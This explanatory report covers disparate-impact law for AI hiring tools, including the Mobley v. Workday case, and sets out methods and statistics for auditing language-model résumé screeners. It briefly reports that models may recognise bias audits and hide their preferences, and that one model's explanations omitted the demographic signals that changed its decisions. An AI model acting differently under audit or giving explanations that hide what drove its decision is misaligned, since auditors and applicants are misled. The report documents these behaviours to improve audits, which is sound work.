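On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), the order told all agencies to make enforcing this liability a low priority and to reassess pending cases. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the three steps remained in the U.S. Code.

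The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then withdrew from these cases. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reported that an internal memo told staff to close nearly all pending charges that rested only on disparate impact by 30 September 2025. By the end of October, staff were to send the workers letters giving them 90 days to sue on their own. One worker sued the agency for closing her charge. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review, the EEOC also eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, who would have analysed selection rates.

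In June 2026 the agency adopted an enforcement plan that prioritizes disparate treatment and rules out new litigation over disparate impact. Brooks, DeGroff and Scroggins (2026), who advise employers, point out that the plan acknowledges disparate impact as a valid theory under the statute, and that private plaintiffs and states can still use it.

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on 9 June 2026 at the request of the EEOC's chair. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for effects alone and so push them to make decisions by race. In its view, disparate impact is only a way of uncovering practices likely to involve intentional discrimination. The opinion does not bind courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says employers can still be liable but should expect defendants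 to use the opinion's arguments.

The Guidelines were still in force on the day of the opinion. By late October, the EEOC had asked the White House to review a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Rescinding them would remove the four-fifths rule from the agency's guidance, but plaintiffs could still present impact ratios and significance tests in court.

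Since these changes, a name effect is evidence for the theory that federal enforcers prioritise, including when it favours a minority group. A low impact ratio alone is not enough to interest them, although the Office accepts that statistics can be one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that this leaves a gap. She writes that automated tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, and that disparate-impact law applies the right test, which is whether the tools measure what the job requires.

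### State and European rules

State laws differ on whether discrimination requires intent. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, so unequal outcomes can support a claim without proof of intent. It also bars employers from using ZIP codes as proxies for protected traits. A Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate. Under that law, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. An impact ratio of 0.6 could therefore support a claim in Illinois but would not be enough by itself under the Texas law.

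California's regulators apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). Under regulations in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer did or did not test for bias is relevant both to a claim and to the defence. This gives employers a reason to run audits, but they may be deterred by the risk that an audit could produce evidence against them.

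The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk and requires conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring for them. These duties apply even if no rejected applicant has presented evidence of a name effect or a low impact ratio.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading US case on these questions is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023. Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools disproportionately rejected applicants like him because of race, age and disability. Workday sells the tools and the employers do the hiring, so the court first had to decide whether the vendor could be liable. It rejected the argument that Workday is an employment agency. But it accepted that Workday may be its customers' agent, because they had plausibly delegated the rejecting and advancing of candidates to it, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination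 Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains.

According to *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (Dorrian, 2025), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and let the case against Workday continue mostly on disparate impact. On 16 May 2025 she gave preliminary certification to a nationwide group of applicants over 40. She reasoned that their claims belonged together because they all depend on whether Workday's recommendation system has a disparate impact on applicants over 40.

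The plaintiffs later added three people to the case, along with claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. On 22 June 2026, Lin let the California claims of race, sex and age discrimination proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she found a sufficient link to the state because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there. Applicants who live elsewhere may therefore be able to use California law. She also allowed one plaintiff to argue that the tools use proxies for disability, such as gaps that suggest medical leave. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

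Workday also argues that federal age discrimination law gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. Two federal appeals courts have agreed in other cases, HR Dive reports, but neither covers California. Lin ruled against Workday, and in July 2026 she refused to let it appeal immediately. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't help Workday here, because it expressly leaves age discrimination aside.

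These rulings settle what the plaintiffs may claim, but the court has not yet decided whether the tools discriminate. The certified question is about group outcomes, so the plaintiffs will need selection rates for applicants over and under 40, or something close to them. A single ratio pooled across Workday's customers might not be enough, because the pymetrics results varied so much between positions. The judge also held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data, so the plaintiffs will have to do without it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* dates that ruling to about 1 June 2026.

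In a public statement quoted by The American Bazaar, Workday said that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", and that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they don't harm protected groups. The first part, which a name-swap audit could help to support, would answer a claim of disparate treatment but not one of disparate impact. A tool that never considers age can still reject older applicants more often, for example by giving less weight to experience from long ago. The standard audits would not reveal this, because first names are at best a rough guide to age and New York City's required impact ratios cover only sex, race and ethnicity.

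## How names, wording and answer format change a name-swap result

Researchers auditing versions of the same language model have reached opposite conclusions. Gaebler's team found that GPT-3.5 rated teachers slightly higher under Black, Hispanic and Asian names than under white ones, and women slightly higher than men. Gao's team found that GPT-3.5-turbo more often advanced men and candidates with white-coded names. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) lists eight earlier audits of language models. Two found an advantage for women and minorities, four found a disadvantage, and two had mixed results.

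Differences between models explain some of the variation in audit results. But the audits also used different names, prompts and answer formats, so a result may depend partly on the test's design.

### What a name signals besides race

Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, collected ratings of perceived race for 1,000 common American first names, and ratings of 26 social and personal traits for 336 of them. The trait ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and sex, so an audit needs many names per group.

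Class is the best-known example. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, used New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012 to find names that were equally distinctive but differed in the mother's education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of children with the name had Black mothers, but only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% for Jabari. Gaddis then asked nearly 7,900 people which race they associated with various names. They were more likely to see names such as DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than names typical of more educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia. An auditor who wants a clear racial signal will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a lower social class.

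Names also suggest age. Johfre, in *Sociological Science*, tested 228 American names and found that most of them strongly signal age, and that people more often perceive older-sounding names as white than as Black. Perceived age poorly matched the true average birth year, so an auditor can't correct for perceived age with birth records alone. Names also differ in how foreign they sound, which probably matters most in audits of Asian and Hispanic names.

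These extra signals may or may not distort the results. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred social class from the names in their experiment. In *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, Butler and Homola used an audit with many aliases to test whether people respond to the race a name suggests or to something else, and they defended using such names. But both studies measured how people respond, and a language model may respond differently.

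*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. When asked to guess a person's schooling from the surname alone, seven of the eight models gave elite surnames a significantly higher chance of a prestigious education than common ones. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the difference was 62 percentage points. The same surnames made almost no difference when the models scored otherwise identical applications for jobs, fellowships and other places. For five models, the study could rule out an effect larger than 0.10 standard deviations, and the other three showed no consistent preference for elite names. A model can therefore associate names with class without using that association to score applicants, although results might differ for American first names.

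Gaddis found that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York State in those years had a name more common among the children of Black mothers than of white mothers. Most Black applicants' names therefore signal race more weakly than the names in a typical audit. If a model responds to distinctively Black names, the audit probably overstates how much names contribute to the gap in selection rates among real applicants.

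### Can an auditor swap race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raises a deeper objection in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019). An audit treats race as an attribute that researchers can change while holding everything else about a person fixed. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race can't be separated out this way because it consists of social relations and meanings, including how others treat a person and what they infer from that person's background. On this view, an auditor who decides what to hold fixed has already taken a position on what race is and which kinds of treatment are unfair.

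One reply is that an audit only needs to measure the effect of the name that signals race. A program can replace that name, whatever race itself is. If the replacement changes the decision, the employer's system treats otherwise identical applications differently because of a name that people associate with a racial group. An employer would have trouble defending that under any theory of race.

The reply works well for a positive result but less well for a null one. An auditor who finds no name effect has shown only that these names made no detectable difference, not that race doesn't matter to the system. Even a positive result can need the kind of judgement Kohler-Hausmann describes. Suppose a model marks down applicants named DaQuan but not those named Jabari. More data wouldn't settle whether to count this as part of the racial gap. One auditor might exclude it as a class effect, while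 another might include it, arguing that penalising a name common among poorer Black families is a form of racial discrimination.

### Names, dialect and plain statements

If a name effect reflected how a model treats a group, other signals of the same group should produce similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts on GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B. The prompts were requests for advice on health, salaries and legal problems, so they resemble chatbot conversations more than job applications. The researchers signalled the user's race with a first name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation from a user of that race, or a plain statement.

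For each signal, the team measured how much the answer to each prompt changed compared with a version that had no signal. They then correlated these changes to see whether different signals for the same group changed the answers in the same pattern. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.99 between names from different lists and 0.84 between names and plain statements. Dialect had an average correlation of 0.49 with the other signals.

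The group a model favoured also depended on the signal. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two signals produced clear racial differences in opposite directions. Results for names rarely differed from the majority of signals, but names also produced almost no difference between Black and white users. An auditor who used only names would often have concluded that race made no difference, while one who used dialect might have found a gap.

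One possible reason is that the models often didn't connect the names with a race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked the models whether the user was Black, white or of unknown race, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for between 8.6% and 35.6% of prompts with Black-associated names, depending on the list. When the prompt stated that the user was Black, it did so 99.3% of the time. Gaebler's team had found that models usually identified the intended group more than 90% of the time, but those applications included surnames and other details, while Tonneau and colleagues used only first names. A null result is hard to interpret unless the auditor knows that the model connected the names with the intended groups.

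The race that GPT-5.2 inferred also predicted its salary advice. In an analysis that controlled for the signalled race and the wording of the prompt, it recommended about $1,240 a year more when it inferred that the user was Black rather than white. The signalled race itself had no statistically significant effect. But a model can respond to a signal without naming the group. OLMo2-7B never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed either other model's answers. It may have reacted to the grammar or vocabulary alone, which could disadvantage an applicant who writes that way just as much.

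### Ratings, decisions and rankings

Lukk proposed that answer format explains much of the disagreement among earlier audits. The benchmark contains 600 requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, written to resemble appeals on the fundraising site GoFundMe. The 14 models tested favoured minority names when they rated appeals one at a time, but put some minority groups slightly lower when they ranked appeals side by side.

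*FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025), an earlier test of résumés, showed a similar inconsistency between scoring and ranking. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for five racial groups were all within 0.03 points of its score for the unaltered résumés. When the same model ranked five applicants, one from each group, it placed Black applicants near the top on average and Native American applicants near the bottom, with an average rank of 4.3. However, the five résumés in each ranking came from different people, so differences in the résumés may have contributed.

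Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models. Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other two, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B, are open models that anyone can download. Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes/no decisions and ranked applications in groups of four. For each field and answer format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with white names, and women's names with men's. They planned all 36 comparisons before collecting the data.

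After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none was significant. The reversal didn't appear either. In hiring, ratings for Black names averaged 0.047 points higher than those for white names, about half the advantage Lukk reported. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.092, so a small advantage may exist. When the researchers turned on reasoning for two of the models, their gap fell from 0.075 points to 0.009, but this check was only exploratory.

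The first ranking test put Black names 0.03 places ahead of white names in hiring, but the interval ran from 0.15 places behind to 0.20 ahead, too wide to support much of a conclusion. The researchers then had each of the five models rank 600 more sets of four applications, which brought the estimate to 0.008 places. The new estimate was precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as 0.067 places, the biggest that Lukk had found for any group. The researchers could not rule out a penalty of that size in lending or triage.

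These results suggest that format matters less for names in current models than the older audits implied, but they don't show that the older audits were wrong. Part of the reversal may come from Vohra and Ravikiran letting the models give tied ranks, whereas earlier tests forced them to put someone last. When Vohra and Ravikiran ran Lukk's original appeals on the five newer models, the estimated effects were in the same directions as Lukk's but too uncertain to confirm them.

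### A format can be too coarse to show a difference

An audit can also find no difference because the answer format cannot register one. Roy and colleagues tested this by removing three required qualifications from a résumé for each of 14 jobs. The table shows the share of jobs for which each model's average answer then became less favourable.

| Model | Yes/no decision | Grade from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
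|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

Removing three required qualifications changed Nemotron's yes/no decisions for only two of the 14 jobs. If such a removal rarely changes a model's decision, a new name is unlikely to change it either. An auditor could therefore find no name effect in yes/no decisions even if names shifted the model's underlying assessment. Names might still affect who is chosen if an employer uses the same model's scores to pick its top ten applicants.

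Roy and colleagues therefore relied mainly on scores to test the effect of names. They gave each résumé 80 Indian names. Some had surnames common among Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special protection under India's constitution, and the rest had other surnames. They found no statistically significant difference between the two sets, though individual scores sometimes differed greatly. After the researchers removed two qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, GPT-OSS-120B gave it 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other large differences favoured surnames common in the protected groups. The researchers picked these examples after seeing the results, so they may reflect ordinary variation between runs.

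A parallel test used 400 first names that Americans associate with white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or South Asian people. Three models showed no significant differences between pairs of groups, but Nemotron showed 29. For one orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The study found little or no name effect overall, but a firm that uses Nemotron would need to investigate these differences. The name tests scored candidates individually, so they don't show how names would affect the results if the same models ranked candidates side by side.

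### Side-by-side tests and models that recognise them

Vohra and Ravikiran found that showing a model one résumé under several names, the most obvious way to test a ranking, reveals nothing about current models if ties are allowed. They built four kinds of comparison, each with four applications. Afterwards, in a new session, they showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. Some prompts gave the model five answers to choose from, and others let it answer in its own words.

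| Applications in the comparison | Rankings with ties | Called a fairness test (from a list) | Called a fairness test (own words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile, names from four racial groups | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same profile, names from one group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different profiles, names from four racial groups | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different profiles, names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

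The result in the first row has two possible explanations, and the design can't separate them. The models may have recognised a test of racial bias and hidden their preferences, or they may have followed the instruction that equal ranks were acceptable for equal applications. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first, because every set of identical profiles also looked like a test.

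The answer format also affected how often the models identified a comparison as a fairness test. When they chose from a list of answers, they gave that label to 74% of the comparisons in the last row, although these contained no racial contrast. When they answered in their own words, they did so only 5% of the time. The list probably suggested the answer. An auditor who used only the list would have concluded that disguising the test had failed.

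Other tests could still miss a gap because the model recognizes that it is being tested. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 among several appeals. When the appeals differed only in the names, the models usually split the money equally, and the racial gap averaged $36. It rose to $121 when the appeals also differed in content. The second design looks less like a test, but it also gives the models a reason to treat the appeals differently, so recognition may not explain the whole increase.

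Sending each version in a separate request, as Gao's team did, avoids most of this problem. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models one application at a time, and none of the models' free-form descriptions of the request identified it as a fairness test.

### The order of the candidates

When a model ranks candidates side by side, a candidate's position in the list can affect the result as much as the candidate's name. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised comparisons, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This advantage was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or sex on the same outcome. The difference is within the margin of error, so the true position effect may not be larger.

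Roy and colleagues found the opposite preference. All four models they tested were more likely to choose the stronger of two résumés when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models picked one résumé out of four, they chose the strongest most often when it came last.

An auditor therefore can't assume which position a model favors and correct for it. It is safer to rotate the order so that every group appears in every position equally often. If white names always came first, a position effect would look like racial bias. Similarly, if an employer lists real applicants alphabetically, a model that favors one end of the list could disadvantage groups whose surnames cluster at the other.

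### Typing errors and line breaks

Some systems rank résumés with an embedding model instead of asking a language model to compare them directly. The embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the system selects the résumés whose numbers are most similar to those of the job posting. Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, tested four such models, all several generations old, on 525 synthetic résumés and 1,175 real ones. They took the best matches for each job, changed the name on a résumé and checked whether it was still among the best matches.

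Among the synthetic résumés, changing a name to one associated with another race or sex pushed a top-five candidate out of the top five 46% of the time on average. Replacing a name with another from the same group had about the same effect, so the 46% rate does not by itself show discrimination. Some edits that a recruiter would barely notice also had about the same effect. With one model, mistral-embed, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73% of the top five.

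These numbers are large partly because many of the synthetic résumés were similar, so a tiny change in score could move one several places. Also, a résumé already in the top five can only stay there or drop out, so even random changes will push some out.

Some of the changes were too lopsided to be random instability alone. Mistral-embed dropped 63% of top-five résumés when a man's name became a woman's, but only 28% when a woman's name became a man's. Seshadri and colleagues also added awards, clubs and volunteering that suggested the applicant's background. This raised the share of excluded résumés by 16 percentage points for changes from white to Black and by 3 points for changes from Black to white, so a test of names alone would have missed much of the difference.

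### Company details and selective hiring

Most of these audits used short, generic prompts. An employer's prompt usually contains more, such as a description of the company and instructions on how selective to be. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested whether such details change the result. The study used real résumés from the information technology sector, and every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate.

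With a simple prompt, the models showed almost no gap between Black and white candidates. The researchers then added to it the name, location and culture description of a real company, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's description, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumé. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Any gaps favoured Black candidates and women.

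Meta's description included phrases about people from all backgrounds, which might have encouraged this. But when the researchers removed those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size.

The answer format changed the result again. When the models had to explain their reasoning before answering yes or no, the gap seen with Meta's description in the prompt disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that instruction, so the researchers replaced it with an older model.

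Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the signal of race or sex changed, but none of its written explanations mentioned race or sex. They discussed only qualifications, so they would not have revealed the bias to a recruiter.

Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and tested college affiliations. The models favoured applicants connected to Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those connected to Georgetown or Emory. The researchers then altered the open models' internal calculations to neutralise the patterns that distinguished racial groups in a separate set of examples. This reduced the gaps, including those caused by college affiliations, to below 2.5 points. The result suggests that, at least in this task, the models linked names and colleges to a shared representation of race. Tonneau's results give reason to doubt that every signal works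 this way.

These models are now out of date, and the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The gaps could be smaller in current models. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results don't settle whether they are, because their prompts contained only a brief instruction and the applications.

### What a credible audit includes

An employer should audit the system with the same prompt, company description, answer format, reasoning setting and cut-off that it uses to screen real applicants. Rewording a short instruction may not matter much, but adding a company profile or asking for the top 10% of applicants has changed results before.

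The audit needs many names per group, matched across groups on perceived class and age. The auditor should ask a separate copy of the model which race and sex each name suggests. It also helps to test a second signal that real applicants use, such as a club or college, and to report its effect separately. For comparison, the auditor should swap names within each group and make a few harmless edits to spacing or phrasing.

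A null result needs evidence that the audit could have found an effect. One check is to remove a required qualification and see whether the answer changes. Another is a planted disparity, a gap of known size that the auditor adds to the data on purpose. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four gaps in their triage rankings and checked whether their analysis recovered them. The sizes are in standard deviations:

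| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected the two larger gaps but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. Small gaps can still matter, since a shift of 0.10 lowers the impact ratio to about 0.84 when an employer selects the top 10%. An auditor can plant a disparity to learn which gaps the test would probably miss, and should state that limit next to the null result.

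The auditor also has to check that each group received equally strong applications. Vohra and Ravikiran found an imbalance of this kind in their own work. They reran a smaller set of hiring applications with two reworded prompts to test the effect of wording. One prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black names by 0.32 points compared with white names. But they had accidentally assigned more of the Black names to weaker applications. Under the original prompt, the applications with Black names already averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for those with white names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect of the new wording on the racial gap shrank to 0.01 points. They then reassigned the names so that every application had an equal number from each group, and the apparent penalty didn't return.

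## Small samples in both kinds of audit

When a group is small, one applicant's result can move the group's impact ratio across the four-fifths line. Suppose a screening agent advances 60 of 200 applicants from group A and 9 of 40 from group B. The selection rates are 30% and 22.5%, so group B's impact ratio is 0.75. If one more applicant from group B had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.83.

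The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the 1978 guidelines gives a similar example, in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, also a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, Black applicants would have had the higher rate, 20% against 18.75%. The EEOC considers it generally inappropriate to act on a result that one different hire would reverse, unless the lower rate continues over time.

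### A confidence interval for the ratio

The ratio is exactly 0.75 for these 240 applicants, but the employer doesn't know how the agent would treat other applicants like them. A confidence interval estimates how far the ratio for similar applicants could be from 0.75.

Chance errors in a ratio are lopsided, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Logarithms even this out, since the logarithms of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from the logarithm of 1. If *x* of a group's *n* applicants advance, the variance of the logarithm of the group's selection rate is approximately 1/*x* − 1/*n*. The two groups are separate people, so their variances add up, and the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of the sum:

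√(1/9 − 1/40 + 1/60 − 1/200) ≈ 0.313

The natural logarithm of 0.75 is −0.288. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a range of −0.901 to 0.325, which converts back to a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 1.38. The data are therefore consistent with a system that advances group B at less than half of group A's rate, and with one that favours group B.

Most of the uncertainty arises because only nine people in group B advanced. With ten times as many applicants from group A and the same selection rates, the interval would still run from 0.42 to 1.34. If nobody from group B advances, the formula divides by zero, so analysts often add 0.5 to each count.

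In 2000, Morris and Lobsenz proposed reporting the impact ratio with this kind of interval, according to *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* (2023), a review that also covers hiring. The review recommends the logarithmic method for samples of about 50 or fewer, because intervals calculated directly from the ratio can be erratic at that size.

### How many applicants are enough

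The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With two groups of equal size, true selection rates *s*₁ and *s*₂, and the usual 5% significance level, the number of applicants needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)] / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 30% and 22.5%, the formula gives about 540 applicants in each group, or 1,080 in total. If group A is five times as large as group B, as in the example, the employer needs about 330 applicants from group B and 1,650 from group A.

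With 200 applicants in group A and only 40 in group B, a z-test has about 14% power to detect that the agent advances group B at three-quarters of group A's rate. If 60 of group A's applicants advance, the test finds a significant gap only when five or fewer of group B's do, a ratio of 0.42 or lower.

### Fisher's exact test

The z-test relies on a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when counts are very small. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation by counting the possible outcomes. In another of the EEOC's examples, 20 men and 10 women apply, and the employer selects three men and one woman, giving an impact ratio of 0.67. The test gives the probability that at most one woman would be selected if the employer chose four applicants at random.

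There are 27,405 ways to choose four people from a pool of 20 men and 10 women. In 4,845 of them all four are men, and in 11,400 exactly one is a woman, so women would get at most one place in 59% of random draws. Even if the employer had selected no women, the most extreme outcome possible, the result would not have been statistically significant evidence of a disadvantage for women, because it happens in 18% of random draws.

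Fisher's test is also conservative. Because applicants are counted in whole numbers, its real false-alarm rate is usually well below the intended 5%. For the 240 applicants above, the probability of a gap at least this unusual is 0.44 under Fisher's test and 0.34 under the z-test. Biddle and Morris (2011), in *Using Lancaster's Mid-P Correction to the Fisher's Exact Test for Adverse Impact*, note that statisticians have questioned using Fisher's test by default. Lancaster's correction counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the example with ten women, it lowers the probability from 59% to 38%.

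A better test can't make up for a small sample, however. *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small* (Collins and Morris, 2008) compared several tests and found that significance testing is of limited value in small samples because it has low power.

### False alarms and missed gaps

An auditor can apply the four-fifths rule alone, a significance test alone, or both. The table shows roughly how often each approach would flag a disadvantage for group B if group A had 200 applicants and a true selection rate of 30%, and group B had 40 applicants.

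| Group B's true selection rate | True ratio | Four-fifths rule alone | z-test alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.00 | 22% | 2% | 2% |
| 22.5% | 0.75 | 59% | 14% | 14% |
| 15% | 0.50 | 92% | 50% | 50% |

The first row shows that the four-fifths rule alone would falsely flag more than one in five even-handed systems. The z-test almost never flags such systems, but it misses half of the systems that advance group B at half of group A's rate. Requiring both gives the same results as the z-test here, because in groups this small the impact ratio has to be far below four-fifths for the difference to be statistically significant.

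In very large samples, the four-fifths rule becomes a stricter condition for flagging a disparity than statistical significance. With 10,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 50% and 47%, the difference is statistically significant (*z* = 4.2), but the impact ratio is 0.94, above the 0.8 threshold.

Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, used simulations to measure how often the four-fifths rule gives false alarms. They gave majority and minority applicants identical distributions of scores and put them through two selection steps. With 200 applicants, 24 of them from the minority, the rule gave a false alarm 10% to 35% of the time. Requiring a statistically significant difference as well as a ratio below four-fifths made false alarms much rarer. A second simulation used realistic group differences in test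 scores. An employer that gave a cognitive ability test and then a structured interview would break the rule about 75% of the time, so in practice many alarms reflect real differences in selection rates.

Agencies chose the four-fifths rule because, as the EEOC explains, a significance test is likely to miss even a large real difference when an employer selects few people. *Statistical Approaches for Assessing Disparate Impact in Fair Housing Cases* reports that Morris and Lobsenz also found low power, both for the usual test of the difference in rates and for a test of the ratio. They suggested accepting more false alarms or testing for a disadvantage in one direction only. Whether a false alarm or a missed difference is worse depends on the use. A false alarm may lead an employer to do an unnecessary validity study, while a missed difference allows the system to keep putting applicants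 at a disadvantage.

*Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that courts use these tests to evaluate a practice after the fact, but developers also use them as targets when they build a model. A developer with a small test set could easily reach a target of "no significant gap" without making the model any fairer.

### Minimum group sizes

Some analysts leave out groups or jobs with too little data. In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues included a position only if at least 30 applicants had reported their race, a minimum they attribute to EEOC guidance. The EEOC's answers about small numbers contain no such figure and use examples like those above.

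Thirty applicants are still very few. If 15 are white and 15 are Black, and nine of the white applicants advance, the gap is significant only if three or fewer of the Black applicants advance, a ratio of 0.33 or lower. A minimum of 30 removes the least reliable ratios but doesn't make the rest precise. It also removes some real disparities, which is partly why Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate adverse impact.

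New York City's audit law sets its cutoff as a share of the data instead, letting auditors leave out categories below 2%. Similarly, under the federal guidelines, the EEOC asks employers to check a group if it makes up at least 2% of the local labour force or more than 2% of the applicants.

A group's share of the applicants is a poor guide to how precise its impact ratio is. In a pooled audit of 50,000 applicants, a group with a 1% share has 500 members, enough for a fairly precise ratio, but the auditor is allowed to leave it out. In an audit of 150 applicants, a group of three people is exactly 2% of the data, so the auditor has to include it, even though its selection rate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

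### Many requests to a model can still be a small sample

An auditor who swaps names can send a model thousands of requests in an afternoon, but requests that reuse the same few résumés and names aren't independent observations. The hiring part of Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, for example, made thousands of requests but used only 12 résumés and ten names for each racial group.

Because each résumé appears under every name, differences in quality between résumés cancel out. Two other kinds of variation remain. A name may matter more on some résumés than on others, and names within the same group may receive different scores. If an audit uses *R* résumés and *K* names per group, and sends *N* requests per group, the standard error of the name effect is about

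√(*τ*²/*R* + 2*ν*²/*K* + 2*σ*²/*N*)

Here *τ* is how much the name effect varies between résumés, *ν* is how much scores vary between names in the same group, and *σ* is how much scores vary when the auditor repeats the same request. More repeats shrink only the last term. Suppose scores run from 1 to 5, and *τ* is 0.2, *ν* is 0.1 and *σ* is 0.5. The last column below is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the audit would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors.

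| Design | Requests per group | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 résumés, 10 names per group, one run | 120 | 0.097 | 0.27 |
| Same résumés and names, 100 runs | 12,000 | 0.073 | 0.21 |
| 120 résumés, 100 names per group, one run | 12,000 | 0.024 | 0.07 |

Repeating every request 100 times improves the precision by only a quarter. Using the same 12,000 requests to test more résumés and names makes the audit three times as precise. An analyst who treated the 12,000 requests in the second row as independent would leave out the first two terms and report a standard error of 0.006, less than a tenth of the correct figure. Small chance differences due to the choice of names could then look like strong evidence of bias.

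Auditors deal with this by clustering, which means treating related answers as a unit when they calculate the uncertainty. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, clustered by the original application when calculating their intervals. This accounts for the link between the eight versions of each application, but not for the link between the 40 or so applications that shared each name. If several candidates apply to the same posting, an auditor also has to cluster by posting, as Gao's team did by resampling whole postings.

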